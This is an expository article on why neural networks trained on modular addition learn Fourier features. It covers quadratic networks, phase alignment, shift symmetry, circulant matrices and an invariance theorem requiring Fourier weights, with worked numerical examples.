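# Why neural networks trained on modular addition learn Fourier features

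## Modular addition and the cosine patterns that networks learn

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by a whole number p, called the modulus. The inputs and the answer are all residues, the whole numbers from 0 to p−1.

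Since 2022, researchers have used modular addition as a test case for studying which weights a neural network learns when many different settings would solve the task, and why. It is fairly settled that the trained weights form cosine waves when plotted against the residues. Why training reaches these weights is harder to explain, and current theories account for different parts of it.

### The task and the network

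The whole task fits in a p × p table, with one cell for each of the p² input pairs. For p = 7 there are 49 pairs, and the pair (3, 5) has the answer 1, since 3 + 5 = 8 = 7 + 1. The network treats the problem as classification, with p possible answers, one of them correct. Each input residue is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in that residue's position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding carries no information about size or order, such as the fact that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

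Most of the theory concerns a small network that Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, set out as follows. Each hidden neuron has three weight vectors of p entries each: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the output. Because the inputs are one-hot, the input a simply picks out the entry u(a), and b picks out v(b). The neuron adds these two numbers, squares the result and multiplies it by w(c) to give its contribution to candidate answer c. With m neurons the total is

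f(a, b)[c] = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c), summed over i = 1 to m.

This is the quadratic network. The number f(a, b)[c] is the logit of c, which is the network's score for c, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest logit. Practical networks usually apply a ReLU where this one squares. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. At p = 7, a network with seven equal logits has a loss of log 7, about 1.95 (own calculation), and the loss approaches zero as the right logit grows relative to the others. Gradient descent changes all the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss. Many experiments add weight decay,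 a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. This set-up has no built-in waves, circles or periods.

### Writing a weight vector as a sum of waves

A weight vector over the residues is a Fourier feature if its entries follow a single cosine, so that the entry for residue a is cos(2πka/p + phase). The frequency k is the number of times the cosine repeats over the p residues, and the phase is the angle that shifts it. The frequencies only need to include the whole numbers from 1 to (p−1)/2, because at whole-number points a cosine of frequency p−k takes the same values as one of frequency k with the opposite phase sign. For p = 7, these frequencies are 1, 2 and 3.

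The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any vector over the residues as a sum of such waves. At p = 7 it reads

u(a) = r₀ + r₁ cos(2πa/7 + φ₁) + r₂ cos(4πa/7 + φ₂) + r₃ cos(6πa/7 + φ₃).

The Fourier transform converts the seven entries into seven numbers: a constant, three sizes and three phases. The size at frequency k is (2/p)√(C² + S²), where C is the sum of u(a) cos(2πka/p) over all entries u(a), and S is the same sum with sine in place of cosine. The signs and ratio of C and S determine the phase.

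Every vector has a Fourier description, so it is uninformative that a network's weights have one. The important property is how the sizes of the components are spread across frequencies. A pure cosine has only one frequency, while a one-hot vector is spread equally across all the nonzero frequencies. For example, with p = 7 and the 1 at residue 0, the one-hot vector equals 1/7 + (2/7)[cos(2πa/7) + cos(4πa/7) + cos(6πa/7)], so all three nonzero frequencies have the same size (own calculation). Moving the 1 to another residue changes the phases but not the sizes.

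Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* as the share of a vector's power (squared size, excluding the constant term) at its strongest frequency. A pure cosine scores 1, while a one-hot vector scores 2/(p−1), which is 1/3 at p = 7 and about 0.03 at p = 71 (own calculation).

### How cosines can add

Cosines are useful here because, for any frequency k, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) is largest when the candidate c is the right answer, a + b mod p. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. If p is prime, the cosine is below 1 at every other c, which is one reason for working with primes. With p = 12 and k = 3, by contrast, the cosine reaches 1 at three candidates.

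Here are the values for a = 3, b = 5 and p = 7, where the right answer is 1 (own calculation):

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

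One frequency is enough to get every answer right, but the margin is small. The right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.62, and this gap gets much smaller as p grows. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example at p = 113. Frequency 14 has the value 0.998 at a candidate eight places from the right one, so it hardly separates the two. Frequency 35 has the value −0.990 at that same candidate, so adding the two waves removes the false peak. When all the frequencies are added, as in the last column of the table, every wrong answer gets the same low score.

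A quadratic neuron with cosine weights can produce this wave. Let ω = 2πk/p, u(a) = cos(ωa + α), v(b) = cos(ωb + β) and w(c) = cos(ωc + γ). Squaring u(a) + v(b) gives, among other terms, 2u(a)v(b), which equals cos(ω(a+b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a−b) + α − β) by the product-to-sum formula. Multiplying the part containing a + b by w(c) produces the term ½cos(ω(a+b−c) + α + β − γ), along with others. This term is the wave in the table exactly when γ = α + β, meaning that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. This relation is called phase alignment. The multiplication also leaves terms that do not peak at the right answer, so a single neuron computes modular addition poorly, and a good network needs many neurons whose unwanted terms largely cancel.

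### What training produces

Nanda and colleagues first observed that trained networks do something like this. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113, with fairly strong weight decay. The network fitted its training pairs early but got the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking.

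The discrete Fourier transform of the embedding, the matrix that turns each residue into the network's internal vector, had appreciable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 433 of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation.

A pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To test this, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss markedly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. So the network uses these waves to compute its answers, and the rest of the signal is slightly harmful. Four further runs from other random starting weights also produced cosines, but each had only three or four important frequencies, and the set differed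 each time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of networks, still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm that analysts recover from networks of this kind.

The most detailed current description comes from a simpler network, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained 512 ReLU neurons at p = 23 on all 529 pairs, using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. On a web page with the same title, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that these runs had no weight decay, so the cosines do not depend on it when the network sees the full table.

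In this network the two inputs share one weight vector (u = v). After training, each neuron's input weights and output weights lie almost exactly on cosines of the same frequency. The output phase is twice the input phase, which is phase alignment when α = β. All 11 frequencies occur among the 512 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives the two inputs separate weights, as in the quadratic network above.

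He and colleagues tested whether squares can replace the ReLUs used in the experiments. They took their network trained with ReLUs and swapped in other functions without further training. With squares or absolute values, the network still answered every pair correctly. With the identity function, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about what guessing among 23 answers would give. The part of the ReLU that matters is the part that takes the same value at x and −x, and the square is the simplest function with that property.

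The quadratic network is an imperfect stand-in for the ReLU network. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) shows weights from both kinds of network at p = 71. The quadratic network's weights become pure cosines, while the ReLU network's weights are periodic but slightly jagged.

### A network that solves the task without cosines

The cosine patterns need explaining because there are other ways to do modular addition. As Edelman and colleagues point out, a person can work out the time five hours after nine by counting up, by adding and then subtracting 12, by remembering the answer, or by picturing the hand of a clock turning. Only the last resembles what the trained networks do. Squaring sums of weights does not force a quadratic network to use cosines either, since Morwani and colleagues explicitly construct a quadratic network that works as a lookup table.

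The construction spends two neurons on each input pair. Take the pair (3, 5) at p = 7. For the first neuron, u is 1 at residue 3, v is 1 at residue 5 and w is ¼ at the right answer, 1, with zeros everywhere else. The second neuron is the same except that v and w have their signs flipped. Now feed in some pair (a, b):

- If a = 3 and b = 5, the first neuron adds ¼ × (1 + 1)² = 1 to the logit of the right answer and the second adds −¼ × (1 − 1)² = 0. The total is 1.
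- If only one of the inputs matches, the neurons add ¼ and −¼, which cancel.
- If neither matches, both add 0.

These two neurons therefore respond only to their own pair. With two such neurons for every cell of the table, the right answer always has logit 1 and every wrong answer has logit 0. Scaling up all the weights together widens that gap without limit, so the cross-entropy loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The same construction would store a table of random answers equally well. Since every weight vector is one-hot up to sign and scale, its Fourier spectrum is flat.

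The lookup table needs 2p² neurons, which is 10,082 for p = 71. The networks that Morwani and colleagues trained at that modulus had 500, so their training could not have produced this solution. The construction shows that the task and the architecture do not force a wide enough network to learn cosines, but it shows less about a network of 500 neurons. The weaker claim that correct answers alone cannot force the weights to be exact cosines holds at any width. If a network gets every answer right by a clear margin, small arbitrary changes to its weights leave every answer right, but the changed weights are no longer exact cosines.

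The need to generalise may partly explain why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues learned cosines. It saw 30% of the table during training, and a lookup table built from those pairs would give all-zero logits on the rest. But generalisation can't explain the cosines that He and colleagues found, because they trained on every pair and left nothing to generalise to. Something in the training must favour cosines over other solutions that give the same answers. Morwani and colleagues propose the margin, which is roughly how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others for a given total size of weights. Wang and colleagues object more generally that showing what Fourier features can compute does not show that gradient descent must find them.

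### Three questions

"Why do networks learn Fourier features?" is really three questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

One question is why networks learn the Fourier basis. A lookup table is just as simple as a cosine network if we describe it in terms of single residues instead of waves, so some property of the task or of training must favor waves.

Another question is why each neuron uses only one frequency, since it does not have to. Two products of cosine weights at different frequencies, u₁v₁w₁ and u₂v₂w₂, can be combined into four mixtures (u₁ + s·u₂)(v₁ + t·v₂)(w₁ + st·w₂), where s and t are each +1 or −1. When the four are added, the cross terms cancel, leaving 4(u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂) (own calculation). Paired neurons with flipped signs, as in the lookup table, can compute each mixture. So a quadratic network made entirely of neurons that mix frequencies can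 give the same logits as one made of single-frequency neurons, and its weights would still be sums of cosines.

That still doesn't explain why the neurons combine in one way and not another. Even with one frequency per neuron, a network could use a handful of frequencies, as the transformers did, or all of them, as the 512-neuron network did. Its phases could also bunch together or spread out. In transformers, researchers have also found two different algorithms, Clock and Pizza, that start from the same cosine embeddings.

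## What the symmetry of the task explains and what it leaves open

Modular addition has a shift symmetry. If a + b = c mod p, then (a + s) + (b + t) = c + (s + t) mod p for any s and t. At p = 7, for example, shifting the inputs of 3 + 5 = 1 by s = 2 and t = 4 gives 5 + 2 = 0, which is also correct. With the right s and t, a shift takes any cell of the addition table to any other, so no cell is special. The symmetry explains the Fourier basis, but not why each neuron ends up with a single frequency.

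### Why shifts lead to waves

Consider a linear map on weight vectors, which is a p × p matrix M that turns one list of p numbers into another. Suppose that M commutes with shifts, so that shifting a list and then applying M gives the same result as applying M and then shifting. The entry of M in row a and column b must then equal the entry in row a + 1 and column b + 1. Each entry therefore depends only on a − b, and p numbers determine the whole matrix. A matrix of this kind is a circulant matrix. For p = 5 it looks like this:

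| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | m₀ | m₄ | m₃ | m₂ | m₁ |
| a = 1 | m₁ | m₀ | m₄ | m₃ | m₂ |
| a = 2 | m₂ | m₁ | m₀ | m₄ | m₃ |
| a = 3 | m₃ | m₂ | m₁ | m₀ | m₄ |
| a = 4 | m₄ | m₃ | m₂ | m₁ | m₀ |

The Fourier waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix, meaning that the matrix only multiplies them by a number. This is easiest to see with the complex wave e^(2πika/p), which packs cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) into one expression. Applying M to this wave gives, at position a,

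Σ_d m_d e^(2πik(a−d)/p) = e^(2πika/p) · Σ_d m_d e^(−2πikd/p).

The last sum doesn't contain a, so it is the same number at every position.

For example, let M replace each entry with the average of its two neighbours, so m₁ = m₄ = ½ and the rest are zero. The wave cos(2πa/5) has entries 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Averaging the neighbours gives 0.31, 0.10, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.10, which is the same wave multiplied by 0.31. The one-hot vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, ½, 0, 0, ½), which is not a multiple of the original (own calculation).

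The shift by one place is a circulant matrix, and it multiplies each of the p complex waves by a different number. Apart from scaling, the waves are therefore the only vectors that every shift maps to a multiple of themselves. In this sense, the shift symmetry determines the Fourier basis.

### Characters and the free phase

Group theory describes the same fact in terms of representations. A representation of the cyclic group assigns a matrix R(s) to each residue s so that R(s + t) = R(s)R(t), which turns the addition of residues into the multiplication of matrices. The smallest representations use 1 × 1 matrices, which are numbers χ(s) with χ(s + t) = χ(s)χ(t). For the cyclic group, these are the characters. Adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, so the pth power of χ(1) must be χ(0) = 1. Exactly p complex numbers satisfy this, and each gives one character, e^(2πiks/p) for k = 0 to p−1. *Harmonics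 of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) defines the Fourier transform as the change of basis to these characters, and also proves that certain invariant networks must have Fourier weights.

The networks have real weights, but every character except the constant one is complex-valued. Characters k and p−k are complex conjugates, so a real weight vector must contain both with equal magnitude. Together they span the same plane as cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). At p = 5, the five dimensions of a weight vector split into one for the constant, two for frequency 1 and two for frequency 2.

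A shift by s rotates the plane of frequency k through an angle of 2πks/p. Since this rotation keeps no real direction fixed, the plane can't split any further. Every vector in it has the form r cos(2πka/p + φ), with size r and phase φ. The symmetry distinguishes the plane from other planes but doesn't single out a direction inside it, so the phase is free.

### Unmatched frequencies cancel on the full table

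The symmetry affects learning because training sums contributions from the whole addition table. At the start of training, when the weights are small, the softmax assigns nearly the same probability to every candidate answer. He et al. show that lowering the cross-entropy loss at this stage amounts to raising the correct logit relative to the average logit, summed over all input pairs.

For a quadratic neuron, only the product term in the square contributes to this gap. The term u(a)² doesn't, because for a fixed a the right answer a + b runs through every residue as b does. It therefore raises the right answer no more than the average candidate, and the same goes for v(b)². What remains is proportional, once the constant parts of the weights are set aside, to

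T = Σ u(a) v(b) w(a + b), summed over all p² pairs.

Let u, v and w be characters with frequencies j, k and l. Replacing a by a + s and b by b + t throughout leaves the sum T unchanged, because it still covers the same p² cells, but it also multiplies every term by e^(2πi[(j+l)s + (k+l)t]/p). If this factor differs from 1 for some shift, T equals itself times a number other than 1, so T must be zero. T can therefore be nonzero only when j = k = −l mod p, which for real weight vectors means that all three have the same frequency. At p = 5, there are 64 ways to choose three non-constant characters, and only four of them give a nonzero sum (own calculation).

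Morwani and colleagues derive a formula for a whole neuron. Its average margin, meaning the right logit minus the mean wrong logit, averaged over the table, is

2/((p−1)p²) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over j = 1 to p−1,

where û(j) is the Fourier coefficient of u at frequency j. Each product involves a single frequency, so the frequency-3 part of u never combines with the frequency-5 part of v.

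He and colleagues find the same separation in gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Early in training, how fast a neuron's component at frequency k changes depends only on that neuron's sizes and phases at frequency k. They also prove that if every neuron starts with one frequency at a small enough scale, the other frequencies stay negligible through this early stage. Because each neuron starts with a single frequency, this result shows only that the neuron keeps it.

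The separation weakens as the logits grow, because higher powers of the logits then matter in the softmax. A third power can contain a product of waves with frequencies 1, 2 and −3. These frequencies add up to zero, so the product survives the averaging even though the frequencies differ (own calculation). The separation also depends on having the full table. If some cells are missing, a shift can move a training example to a cell outside the training set, and the cancellation is no longer exact.

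### The network has to learn the symmetry from the labels

Nothing in the network itself favours shifts over any other rearrangement of the residues. Swapping the names of residues 3 and 5 in the first input, for example, has the same effect as exchanging u(3) and u(5) in every neuron. If the starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, the exchanged weights are as likely as the original ones. Each gradient step preserves the exchange, so training on the renamed table gives renamed versions of the same networks with the same probabilities.

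In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for the quadratic network, with separate renamings of the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers. The result extends to adaptive methods such as Adam. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) contains a similar result for renamed answers that covers gradient descent with momentum.

Modular addition is therefore exactly as hard for such a network as any scrambled version of it. At p = 7, renaming can produce 435,456,000 different tables, including the ordinary addition table (own calculation). On a scrambled table, cosine weights would be scrambled in the same way and would look like noise when plotted in the usual order. The smooth curves in trained networks show that the order of the residues came from the labels.

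Mohamadi and colleagues show that if a learner's features stay fixed during training and it treats all renamings alike, it must train on at least a constant fraction of the table's cells to achieve a low squared error across the whole table.

The renaming argument also applies to frequencies. Multiplying every residue by the same nonzero number r keeps correct equations correct. With r = 2 and p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. This renaming turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another, and when p is prime, the right r can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. If a network starts from random weights and trains on the full table, every nonzero frequency must therefore have the same chance of appearing (own calculation). This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the important frequencies differed from run to run, although their transformer was trained on only part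 of the table.

### When the architecture contains the symmetry

A bias towards few frequencies has been proved for some networks with built-in shifts. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied linear networks, which have no ReLU or square between layers. These networks can only compute a weighted sum of the input entries, with weights β, and the sign of the sum decides between two classes. The fully connected version can learn every connection separately, while in the convolutional version each hidden layer is a circulant matrix.

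Both versions can represent every β, but gradient descent leads them to different ones. A fully connected network of any depth approaches the β of smallest ordinary length that separates the classes with a margin of at least 1. This length is the same in the Fourier basis as in the original one, so minimising it doesn't favour sparse spectra. A two-layer convolutional network instead minimises the sum of the sizes of β's Fourier coefficients, which does favour them. For example, one coefficient of size 1 gives the same ordinary length as four of size ½, but the sum is 1 for the single coefficient and 2 for the four (own calculation).

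The difference comes from multiplication. In the Fourier basis, a circulant matrix acts on each frequency separately, so each coefficient of β is a product of one number from each layer. Two factors whose product has size x have the smallest sum of squares, 2x, when each has size √x. With L layers, the minimum is L·x^(2/L), which favours sparse spectra more strongly as L increases. With one layer, it is x², and the bias toward sparsity disappears.

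Gunasekar and colleagues assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For more than two layers, they prove only that the result is a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its minimum. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to linear networks built around any finite group, including non-commutative groups, where the order of combination matters. In an experiment in that paper with the eight rotations and reflections of a square, the network built around that group reached a sparse spectrum, while fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks did not.

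The networks that learn modular addition are fully connected and nonlinear, so these theorems don't apply to them. But there is a useful parallel in the formula of Morwani and colleagues, which also multiplies three coefficients at each frequency. That product comes from summing over the full table rather than from a convolutional architecture. In both cases, the product alone doesn't produce sparsity. The convolutional result also needs gradient descent's bias toward small weights.

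### Symmetric networks whose neurons are not single cosines

The lookup-table network shows the limit of the symmetry argument, because its output has the full symmetry of the task even though its weights are one-hot. Shifting its inputs by s and t shifts its logits by s + t. The shift maps the pair of neurons for one cell to the pair for another, so the symmetry holds for the neurons as a set, not for each neuron separately.

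The same idea works with many other weight shapes. A network can be built from all p² shifted copies of one quadratic neuron, with u shifted by s, v by t and w by s + t. Its logits then depend only on c − a − b. If the logits have a single peak, shifting w can move that peak to the right answer. For example, suppose p = 5, u and v are 1 at residues 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, and w is 1 only at residue 1. The 25 copies together give the right answer a logit of 8, two wrong answers 6 and the other two 4 (own calculation), so the network gets every input right even though none of its weight vectors is a cosine.

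This construction needs 5,041 neurons at p = 71, so it can't show what happens in a narrower network. The four mixtures of two frequencies described earlier need only eight neurons, compared with four when each neuron has a single frequency, and give the same logits up to scale (own calculation). Symmetry therefore doesn't force one frequency per neuron, even in a network only twice as wide.

The separation of frequencies on the full table does not explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. In the average-margin formula, a neuron can have several frequencies at once, and each adds its own term without affecting the others. For a neuron to end up with one, its frequencies have to compete. Morwani and colleagues derive this competition from a limit on the total size of the weights, and He and colleagues derive it from differences in how fast the frequencies grow.

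## A theorem that invariant networks must have Fourier weights

The lookup table has the full symmetry of its task but still has one-hot weights, so a proof that symmetry forces Fourier weights needs a further condition. Marchetti and colleagues found one while looking for a general explanation, based on invariance, of the wave-like features that appear in image models, mammalian brains and networks that do arithmetic. A network is invariant to a symmetry if applying the symmetry to the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, an image classifier should give a rotated photograph the same label as the original.

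The theorem holds for any finite group. For cyclic groups, if a network of a certain kind is invariant to shifts of its input, then the first-layer weights of each neuron form a single complex wave, u(a) = u(0)e^(2πika/p).

The input x can be any list of p complex numbers, not just a one-hot vector. A neuron with complex weights u(a) computes the weighted sum ux = Σ u(a)x(a) and applies an activation function to it.

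### The conditions

The main condition, which Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries, is that the function a network computes almost determines its weights. If two weight settings of the same size give the same output on every input, each neuron's weight vectors in the two settings may differ only by a factor e^(iθ), a complex number of absolute value 1, with the same θ for all p entries. For non-commutative groups, a unitary (length-preserving) matrix replaces this factor.

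A single neuron that outputs |ux|² meets the condition. Multiplying u by e^(iθ) rotates the number ux in the complex plane without changing its absolute value. Any other length-preserving change to u alters the output for some input.

The adjunction property is that shifting the input by s has the same effect as shifting the weights by s the other way. It holds for any network that starts with a weighted sum, because

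Σ u(a)x(a − s) = Σ u(a + s)x(a).

Both sides contain the same products in a different order. The theorem also requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

### The proof for the cyclic group

Take one neuron, with weights u, from an invariant network. Shifting the input by s changes no output, so by adjunction shifting the weights changes no output either. The shift only reorders the entries of u, so the shifted weights have the same size as the original ones. Unitary symmetries then gives a number χ(s) of absolute value 1 with

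u(a + s) = χ(s)u(a) for every a.

Shifting the weights by s and then by t multiplies u by χ(s)χ(t), while a single shift by s + t multiplies it by χ(s + t). Both give the same weights, and u is not zero, so χ(s + t) = χ(s)χ(t). Therefore χ is a character of the cyclic group, with χ(s) = e^(2πiks/p) for some k. Setting a = 0 gives u(s) = u(0)e^(2πiks/p), which is a single wave.

A small case shows what the invariance amounts to. The theorem doesn't need p to be prime, so let p = 4, and compare the outputs |ux|² for an input and the same input shifted by one place (own calculation):

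| Weights u | x = (2, 1, 0, 0) | x = (0, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| complex wave (1, i, −1, −i) | 5 | 5 |
| one-hot (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| sine (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 4 |

Only the complex wave gives the same output in both columns. The real cosine's output differs between them, although the cosine and sine outputs add up to 5 in each.

### Orthogonal neurons give the whole Fourier transform

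Marchetti and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the network has p neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of length √p. Two waves of the same frequency are multiples of each other, so they can't be orthogonal. Each neuron must therefore use a different one of the p possible frequencies. The fixed length makes every |u(0)| equal to 1. The weight matrix is then the whole discrete Fourier transform, except that each neuron's phase remains free.

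### Which networks meet the conditions

The theorem grew out of an architecture that Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues designed to learn an unknown symmetry from data (*Bispectral Neural Networks*, 2022). It has one layer of learnable complex weights, followed by fixed products of three weighted sums. Two of the sums come from neurons i and j, and the third is the complex conjugate of a sum whose weights are the entry-by-entry product of theirs. If the weights of the two neurons are waves of frequencies k and l, this product is a wave of frequency k + l, so the phase changes that a shift causes in the three sums cancel. Marchetti and colleagues generalise the design to products of any degree and to non-commutative groups, and prove that these spectral networks have unitary symmetries. The simplest member of the family is the neuron with output |ux|².

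Other single neurons qualify if no weighted sum close to 0, apart from 0 itself, gives the same output as 0. Then the small inputs x that give the same output as x = 0 are exactly those with ux = 0. These inputs determine u up to a complex factor, and fixing the length of u leaves only a factor of absolute value 1. The sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation function, meets this condition when applied to the absolute value of ux.

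For deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer, which must have complex weights, while later layers can be real. The first-layer weight vectors must be orthogonal, so there can be at most p neurons. The activation function must have a certain kind of curvature at zero. For small inputs, the later layers must reduce to a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant, with distinct, nonzero coefficients.

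The theorem depends on the requirement that the coefficients differ. For example, a network could sum the outputs of p neurons with one-hot weights, each giving |x(a)|² for its own residue a. The sum is the same after any shift, so the network is invariant even though none of its neurons has Fourier weights. The theorem doesn't apply to this network because the later layers give every neuron the same coefficient, 1 (own calculation).

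The link with circulant matrices explains why. If neuron i outputs |uᵢx|² and has coefficient αᵢ, the network computes a quadratic function of x, and invariance forces that function's matrix to be circulant. Up to complex conjugation, the neurons' weight vectors are eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues proportional to αᵢ. When the αᵢ all differ, the weight vectors must be waves. When they are all equal and there are p neurons, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, and any orthogonal set of weight vectors works (own calculation). Almost every choice of coefficients satisfies the theorem's requirement, as Marchetti and colleagues point out, but a network can still have equal coefficients by design or through training.

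### Recovering a group from trained weights

If the weights are the Fourier transform, the group's whole multiplication table can be recovered from them. For the cyclic group, this is the addition table. Suppose every neuron's weight at residue 0 is fixed to be 1. Then the p neurons' weights at residue a form the list e^(2πika/p) for k = 0 to p−1. Multiplying the lists for a and b entry by entry gives the list for a + b mod p.

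For example, with p = 3 and ω = e^(2πi/3), residue 1 has the list (1, ω, ω²) and residue 2 has (1, ω², ω). Multiplying the first list by itself, entry by entry, gives (1, ω², ω⁴). Since ω³ = 1, ω⁴ = ω, and the product is the list for residue 2, matching 1 + 1 = 2 (own calculation).

Trained weights are never exact, so the procedure picks the residue whose list is closest to the product. With exact weights, any two different lists are √(2p) apart, which leaves room for error. Marchetti and colleagues prove how much error is safe, using two quantities:

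- L measures how far the weights are from orthogonal. It is the largest entry, in absolute value, of the difference between W†W and p times the identity matrix, where W is the weight matrix and W† is its conjugate transpose.
- The unitarity defect measures how far the function is from determining the weights. Among pairs of weight settings of equal size whose functions differ by at most δ, it is the largest distance that can remain between a neuron's two weight vectors after the best choice of phase factor.

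For each shift, take δ to be the distance between the network's function before and after shifting its weights. If L is at most p/2 and the defect at this δ is always below

√(1/2 − L/p) / (√(p + L) + 1),

the procedure recovers the whole table without error. The proof shows that each product list then lies less than half the smallest gap away from the correct list, so no other residue can be closer.

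The bound is strict for large groups. With perfectly orthogonal weights it is 0.20 at p = 6 and 0.075 at p = 71, while the weight vectors have lengths of 2.4 and 8.4 (own calculation). For single neurons, Marchetti and colleagues also bound the defect itself. If a neuron's output moves away from its value at zero by at least C|z|ⁿ when the weighted sum is z, the defect is at most

√(2(1 − √(1 − (δ/C)^(2/n)))).

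For |ux|², where C = 1 and n = 2, this is roughly √δ when δ is small (own calculation). A change of 0.01 in the function therefore allows weight vectors of length 1 to move by about 0.1.

The experiment in *Harmonics of Learning* uses the simplest spectral networks. Each training example pairs a random signal with a transformed copy, and the network is not given the group element that produced the copy. The loss penalises any difference between the outputs for the two signals. A second penalty pushes the weights towards orthogonality, which stops the network from becoming invariant by setting all its weights to zero.

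Marchetti and colleagues recovered the correct table, up to a renaming of the elements, for three groups: the cyclic group with six elements, the product of three two-element groups, and the non-commutative group of the six rotations and reflections of a triangle. They also added random noise to the transformed signals and repeated the training 20 times at each noise level. Most runs still gave the right table with noise of up to about 0.5 standard deviations, but the success rate fell sharply beyond a threshold.

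So gradient descent can find Fourier weights without being given the group. However, the two penalties in the loss correspond directly to the theorem's assumptions of invariance and orthogonality, and the cross-entropy loss used for modular addition contains neither.

### How far the theorem reaches for modular addition

The theorem assumes the network is already invariant and doesn't show that training makes it so. *Symmetry and Universality*, a NeurIPS abstract for a talk about such a proof, makes the stronger claim that harmonics are "guaranteed to emerge" in networks trained on tasks that require invariance. That claim would need a further argument, because a network can do well on such a task without being exactly invariant.

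Modular addition doesn't require invariance to a shift of one input, because the answer shifts too. At p = 7, changing 3 + 5 to 4 + 5 changes the answer from 1 to 2. A network with the task's symmetry is instead equivariant, meaning that its logits stay the same only if the candidate answers shift along with the inputs.

The answer stays the same in one special case, when the two inputs shift by opposite amounts. Changing 3 + 5 to 4 + 4, for example, leaves the answer at 1. Marchetti and colleagues note that their results extend to inputs made up of several copies of the group, and here there are two copies, one for each input. If a complex neuron with output |ux + vy|² is invariant to opposite shifts of the lists x and y, the same proof shows that u is a wave of some frequency k and v is a wave of frequency −k. On one-hot inputs a and b, the output is then a constant plus a multiple of cos(2πk(a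 + b)/p + phase), which depends only on a + b (own calculation). This is close to what a neuron in a modular-addition network has to compute.

But the neurons in actual networks have real weights, and the argument is much less useful for them. The factor χ(s) that relates one real weight vector to another can only be 1 or −1. When p is odd, −1 is impossible, because p shifts by one place must return the weights to where they started. Only real neurons with constant weights therefore satisfy the condition (own calculation). A real quadratic neuron with cosine weights changes under opposite shifts because of its term in a − b, and these changes cancel only when the network sums many neurons.

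One way around this is to treat two real neurons as a unit and add their squares, as with the cosine and sine in the table for p = 4. For odd p, invariance then forces a pair with independent weights to be two cosines of the same frequency, a quarter turn apart (own calculation). But the quadratic network doesn't tie its neurons together in such pairs. In their work on group composition, He and colleagues handle real weights by instead letting a neuron select a representation and its complex conjugate together. For the cyclic group, this gives a real cosine.

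The theorem doesn't apply to the whole quadratic network either, because the network lacks unitary symmetries. Exchanging two neurons leaves the function unchanged but can change the weights at each position by more than a phase factor. The lookup table keeps its symmetry through this kind of rearrangement, which the theorem's conditions rule out. The trained networks described earlier are also too wide for the deep-network version, since they have about 500 neurons each and it allows at most p neurons.

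Another problem is that the theorem needs invariance on every possible input list, not only on one-hot inputs. On one-hot inputs, |ux|² equals |u(a)|², so any weights of equal absolute value look invariant. For example, at p = 4 the weights (1, 1, −1, 1) look invariant even though all their Fourier coefficients have the same size (own calculation).

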